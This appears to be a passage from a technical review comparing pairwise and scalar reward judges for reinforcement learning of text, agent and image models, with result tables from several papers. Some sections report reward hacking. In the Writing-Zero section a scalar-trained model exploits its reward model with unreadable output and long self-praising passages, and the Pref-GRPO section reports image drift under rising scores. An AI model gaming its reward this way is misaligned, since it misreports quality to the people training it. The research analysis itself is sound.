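Methods such as GRPO already sample several responses to each prompt, so a pairwise judge suits them well. Two papers give nearly the same reason for using one. As the policy improves, its responses to a prompt become more alike, and a judge that grades them separately gives them almost equal scores. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues had a judge grade the same group repeatedly, and a single response's grade varied between runs about as much as grades varied between responses. GRPO amplifies this noise when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

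The other paper, *Pref-GRPO* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), is about generating images from text. They call the same problem "illusory advantage". When they trained an image model on a scalar reward model's scores, the scores kept rising while the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style.

Both papers replace the grades with ranks or win rates. This doesn't remove the amplification, because they still divide by the standard deviation afterwards, and win rates spread out even nearly identical responses. Any benefit must come from something else, perhaps from comparisons ordering the responses correctly more often, or from ranks, which limit the influence of a single extreme score.

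*Pref-GRPO* includes an experiment that separates these two effects. The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, on 5,000 prompts. One version used the scores of UnifiedReward, a scalar judge. A second converted the same scores into win rates within each group of eight images. A third used win rates from UnifiedReward-Think, a judge that compares two images and reasons about them first. UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well the images match their prompts:

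| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| Scalar scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from the scalar scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Pairwise training gained 5.84 points over scalar scores on UniGenBench. Converting the scores to win rates accounts for only 0.70 points of that gain, and changing the judge accounts for the other 5.14. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the relative objective the key stabilizing factor, because converting the scores already removed much of the drift toward dark images. Win rates may prevent the worst failures even though most of the measured improvement comes from a better judge.

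The better judge both sees two images and reasons before answering, so its advantage may not come from seeing two images. Whitehouse and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between single-response and paired judges when both reasoned about text. A fourth row with a single-image judge that reasons would have helped separate the two effects.

The gain was at least robust to random errors. When the researchers flipped 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. Systematic errors are more dangerous, though, because a policy can learn to exploit them.

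### Agents that plan trips

Zhang and colleagues report a much larger gain. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan trips with online tools, then continued with reinforcement learning. Two strong language models from different developers compared its answers with reference solutions. The fine-tuned model won 16.4% of comparisons that weren't ties. Training with GRPO on separate grades left this unchanged, and GSPO, a related algorithm, raised it to 17.2%. Training with ArenaRL's tournament raised it to 41.8%.

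All the methods used the same judge models and grading criteria, so a more capable judge can't explain the difference. But the judges were given only the final answer for GRPO and GSPO, while for ArenaRL they were also given the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The final evaluation covered both the answer and the steps that led to it, so ArenaRL was trained on information that counted in the evaluation but was missing from the baselines' rewards. The baselines' scores also came from a language model asked to grade one answer at a time, not from a trained scalar reward model. A reward model trained on comparisons might separate similar answers better.

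A second experiment suggests that the details of the tournament matter less than the switch to comparisons or the extra information. With groups of eight, the researchers ranked the responses in five ways:

| Ranking method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| One anchor | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random start | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 32.9% |

The Swiss system compares responses with the same number of wins in each round, while double elimination removes a response after two losses. Even the simplest method, which compares each response only with an anchor, scored 11 points higher than the fine-tuned model. Comparing all pairs added another five points, and the seeded knockout kept nearly all of that gain with far fewer calls.

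On research reports, ArenaRL won 64.3% of comparisons, against 25.2% for both GRPO and GSPO. This gap is hard to interpret because the win rates include only prompts for which a model produced a valid answer. ArenaRL did so 99% of the time, compared with 17% for GRPO and 21% for GSPO, mostly because those two ran out of context. Their failure to finish was a larger problem than their lower win rate, and a length penalty might have fixed part of it.

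The creative writing comparison is probably the fairest of the three, because the task involves no tools and the difference in what the judges read therefore probably matters less. ArenaRL still showed a large gain, averaging 80.3 on three writing benchmarks, compared with 73.6 for GRPO and 72.2 for the model before reinforcement learning.

### A less accurate judge that trained a better writer

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model to write, with either a scalar reward model and GRPO or their pairwise judge and their own algorithm, which compares each response with a random one from the same group. They also trained both versions from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. A separate reward model, which agreed closely with human ratings, scored the results on 211 writing prompts:

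| Starting model | Before training | Scalar judge | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.23 | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3.31 | 3.69 | 3.93 |

The scalar-trained base model learned to exploit its reward model. Some of its early responses were unreadable, and it tended to add long passages explaining how well it had met the request, about seven times as long as those from the pairwise-trained model. It still scored higher on WritingBench, a public benchmark (8.87 against 8.29), so the benchmark seems to share some of the reward model's weaknesses.

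When training starts from the fine-tuned model, the difference is much smaller. People compared the two policies' responses to 166 prompts. They preferred the pairwise-trained policy 28 times and the scalar-trained one 18 times, and the other 120 comparisons were ties. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five.

The pairwise judge achieved this despite being less accurate than the scalar model. It picked the preferred response in 57.5% of creative writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the scalar model, and in 54.8% of everyday writing pairs, compared with 62.8%. One reason is that it learned from only about 10,000 pairs, while the scalar model had 200,000. Jia and colleagues also had to stop its training early because they discarded every pair that the judge got right on all attempts or wrong on all attempts, which eventually removed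 more than 95% of the pairs.

So accuracy can't explain the better policy. The algorithm is a strong candidate, because its rewards are only +1 and −1, so the policy can't chase extreme scores. It also discards a prompt when the verdicts are too one-sided, which in a group of 16 means 13 or more responses get the same verdict. This may be why a random anchor works here although it was the worst choice at ByteDance. An unusually strong or weak anchor removes the prompt from the batch, and the anchors improve along with the policy. Running the same algorithm on the scalar model's scores would have shown how much the judge contributed.

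*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also finds that the most accurate judge is not always the best one to train with, and that the ranking can depend on when training stops. It compares 4-billion-parameter judges that reason before answering with ones that answer immediately. With the trained version of the reasoning judge, the policy reached a peak rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. With the untrained version, the policy was at 542 at that step. The trained judge therefore looks better if an experiment reports only peak ratings, but worse if it reports only final ones. This problem could affect any of the studies above.

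### Pairwise judges in Nvidia's models

Nvidia has used pairwise judges to train released models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to read two responses, reason about them, and give each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. The judge also ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6, where 1 means the first response is far better. During its training, the judge lost reward for each point by which its scores and ranking differed from the human ones, so it learned from both ratings and comparisons.

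The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. Judging every pair would take 120 comparisons, so the developers arrange the responses in a circle and compare each one only with its two neighbours. This takes 16 comparisons, or 32 calls if each pair is judged in both orders. A response's reward is its average helpfulness score across its comparisons. When two responses get the same score, the ranking separates them. For example, if both get a 4 and the ranking is 3, slightly in favour of the first, the scores become 4.5 and 3.5.

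This mixes the two designs. The judge reads pairs, but the reward is an average grade rather than a win rate, so a response can lose both its matches and still earn a high reward if all three responses are good. A response's grades also depend on which neighbours it happens to get.

The policy's hidden reasoning quickly grew longer during training, even though the judge saw only the final answers. The developers added a bonus for responses shorter than others in the same group, which cut the length by 30% without reducing accuracy. They regard the growth as a search for better answers rather than exploitation of the judge, but it shows that a pairwise judge doesn't control length by itself.

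*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of judge and combines its scores in the same way, but compares all pairs of responses to get a cleaner signal. These recipes show that pairwise judges are practical at scale, but provide little evidence about whether scalar reward models would have done worse. *Nemotron 3 Nano* includes no policy trained on a scalar reward model in its RLHF experiments, and instead cites earlier work in which generative judges generalized better than Bradley–Terry models.

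### Keeping single scores

The alternative is to train a judge on comparisons but have it score one response at a time. IRPM and the single-response judge from Whitehouse and colleagues both do this. They keep the reasoning that may account for much of the pairwise judges' advantage, but don't require comparing responses during policy training.

A developer who already has a scalar reward model can also convert its scores to win rates, as in the second version in *Pref-GRPO*. The conversion takes almost no extra compute, although the gain in that paper was small.

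How much pairwise judging slows training depends on the hardware. In *Pref-GRPO*, with eight images per prompt, it took 7 seconds per training step, compared with 3 for scalar scoring. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds, compared with 5. It required 7.5 times as many requests as scalar scoring at that size, but many of them ran in parallel. Long records of an agent's work would take much longer to judge than images.

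The two kinds of reward can also be combined. When Wang and colleagues added a scalar score for how well an image matches its prompt to the preference reward, the UniGenBench score rose slightly, from 69.46 to 70.02, while all four measures of image quality fell a little. The images didn't show the obvious artefacts that appeared with scalar scores alone.

### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Held fixed | What differed | Result | Confounds |
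|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO experiments | Starting model and algorithm | Scalar or pairwise judge | AlpacaEval: 37.6% scalar, 42.6% pairwise | Judges may differ in accuracy for other reasons |
| Xu and colleagues | 70B model, PPO | Scalar score or win probability against an anchor | Internal tests: 50.9 scalar, 52.3 pairwise | Anchor, sigmoid, output format and value function also changed |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Data, starting model, two-stage training | Loss on the difference or separate terms | AlpacaEval, Llama 8B: 5.1 points higher on average with the difference | No separate judge; fixed datasets only |
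| Wang and colleagues (images) | Image model, prompts, GRPO | Scalar scores or pairwise win rates | UniGenBench: 63.6 scalar, 69.5 pairwise | Pairwise judge also reasons; win rates alone gave 64.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues (trip planning) | Starting model, judge models, criteria | Separate grades or a tournament | Win rate: 16.4% with grades, 41.8% with the tournament | Only the tournament's judge read the agent's steps |
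| Jia and colleagues | Fine-tuned starting model | Scalar judge with GRPO or pairwise judge with a new algorithm | Writing score: 3.69 scalar, 3.93 pairwise | Algorithm, judge's training data and reasoning also changed |
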